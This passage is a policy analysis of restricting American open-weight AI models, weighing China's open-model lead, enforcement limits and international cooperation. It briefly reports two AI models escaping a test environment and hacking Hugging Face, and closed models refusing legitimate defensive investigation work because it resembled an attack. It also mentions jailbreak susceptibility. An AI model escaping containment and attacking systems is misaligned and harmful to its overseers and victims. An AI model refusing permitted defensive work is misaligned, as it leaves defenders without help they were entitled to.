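Restriction would achieve most if an American lab wanted to publish a model as good as the best closed ones. If open models stayed four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, blocking the release would keep that model's cyber abilities out of open models for about that long, until Chinese labs caught up. Defenders could use the time to fix software. But the leading American labs almost never publish their best models, so for now restriction would mostly forbid something they already have commercial reasons not to do.

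China's lead has therefore reduced the benefits of restricting American open-weight models more than the harms. Restriction helps mainly if those models are the most dangerous ones available, which for most purposes they probably are not, and it would still affect the many people who use them. This conclusion applies most strongly to a complete ban. A rule that required testing only for the most capable models would do little harm, because it would exempt the small models that account for most downloads. It would mainly guard against a future American release that surpassed every Chinese model.

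### Whether the United States could limit Chinese weights too

MacCarthy rejects the claim that bad actors would simply download a banned model. He argues that they would need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that American law can reach all of these. Governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people break the law, and in his view a ban on dangerous models would likewise make them harder for ordinary people to get.

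This answer works better for large models than for small ones. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so almost nobody could run it at home. Someone refused by American cloud companies would need a foreign provider or expensive hardware. Smaller models can run on a single computer, and people can share them over BitTorrent, as they did with the first Llama. Alibaba's ModelScope is also outside American control. MacCarthy's comparison with guns is weak here because a gun is much harder to copy than a file. Copyright is a closer comparison, and decades of enforcement have made piracy less convenient without ending it.

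MacCarthy accepts that facilities and users abroad are the hard part, and thinks the answer is cooperation with China. He would require every model, foreign or domestic, to pass American safety reviews before entering the American market, which would give China a reason to negotiate. Amodei also writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too.

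Hedlin also wants cooperation but expects restriction to make it harder. He argues that if both countries publish advanced open models, both give something up by agreeing to common standards. If only China publishes them, an American proposal can look like an attempt to hold back China's industry. MacCarthy's approach uses access to American customers to get China to negotiate, while Hedlin's relies on the United States having open models of its own to regulate. The United States could combine the two approaches by requiring American open models to pass a review and subsidizing those that do.

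The effect of restriction on safety also depends on what people use instead of American open models. The Manhattan Institute cites tests by an American government center which found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. (To jailbreak a model is to get past its safeguards with a prompt.) If restriction moved businesses from American open models to Chinese ones, it could expose those businesses to new risks. The difference matters less for deliberate attackers, who can strip the safeguards from any open model.

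Cybersecurity defenders also use Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, carrying out 17,600 hacking actions in five days by Hugging Face's count, according to The Daily Signal. Brookings reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. Hugging Face then made progress with Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. A rule restricting only models developed by American companies would have left Nvidia's version available, but a rule covering all weights that American companies publish might have blocked it.

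Amodei doubts that such cases settle whether openness favors defenders. He worries particularly about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defense would take years. The July letter relies mostly on cyber examples, in which both sides can act fast. Unlike a blanket ban or exemption, a policy based on testing could treat the two fields differently.

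### If Chinese weights stopped coming

The claim that restriction would achieve little depends on Chinese labs continuing to release open models. Webster argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control, and notes that a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

Tighter Chinese licenses would affect the case for American restriction differently than a Chinese ban would. Moonshot released K3 on stricter terms than K2, according to RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under a standard open-source license but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. As Chinese licenses tighten, American restriction would hurt businesses more, because those that follow the law would have fewer free alternatives. It would protect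 no better against misuse, since criminals can ignore license terms.

If the Chinese government stopped its labs from publishing their best new models, American restriction would matter much more, both for safety and for the open-weight lead. An American release could then go well beyond the Chinese weights already released, so blocking it might keep a dangerous ability out of reach for longer than a few months. But the same release could also win back the open-weight lead, and blocking it would prevent that.
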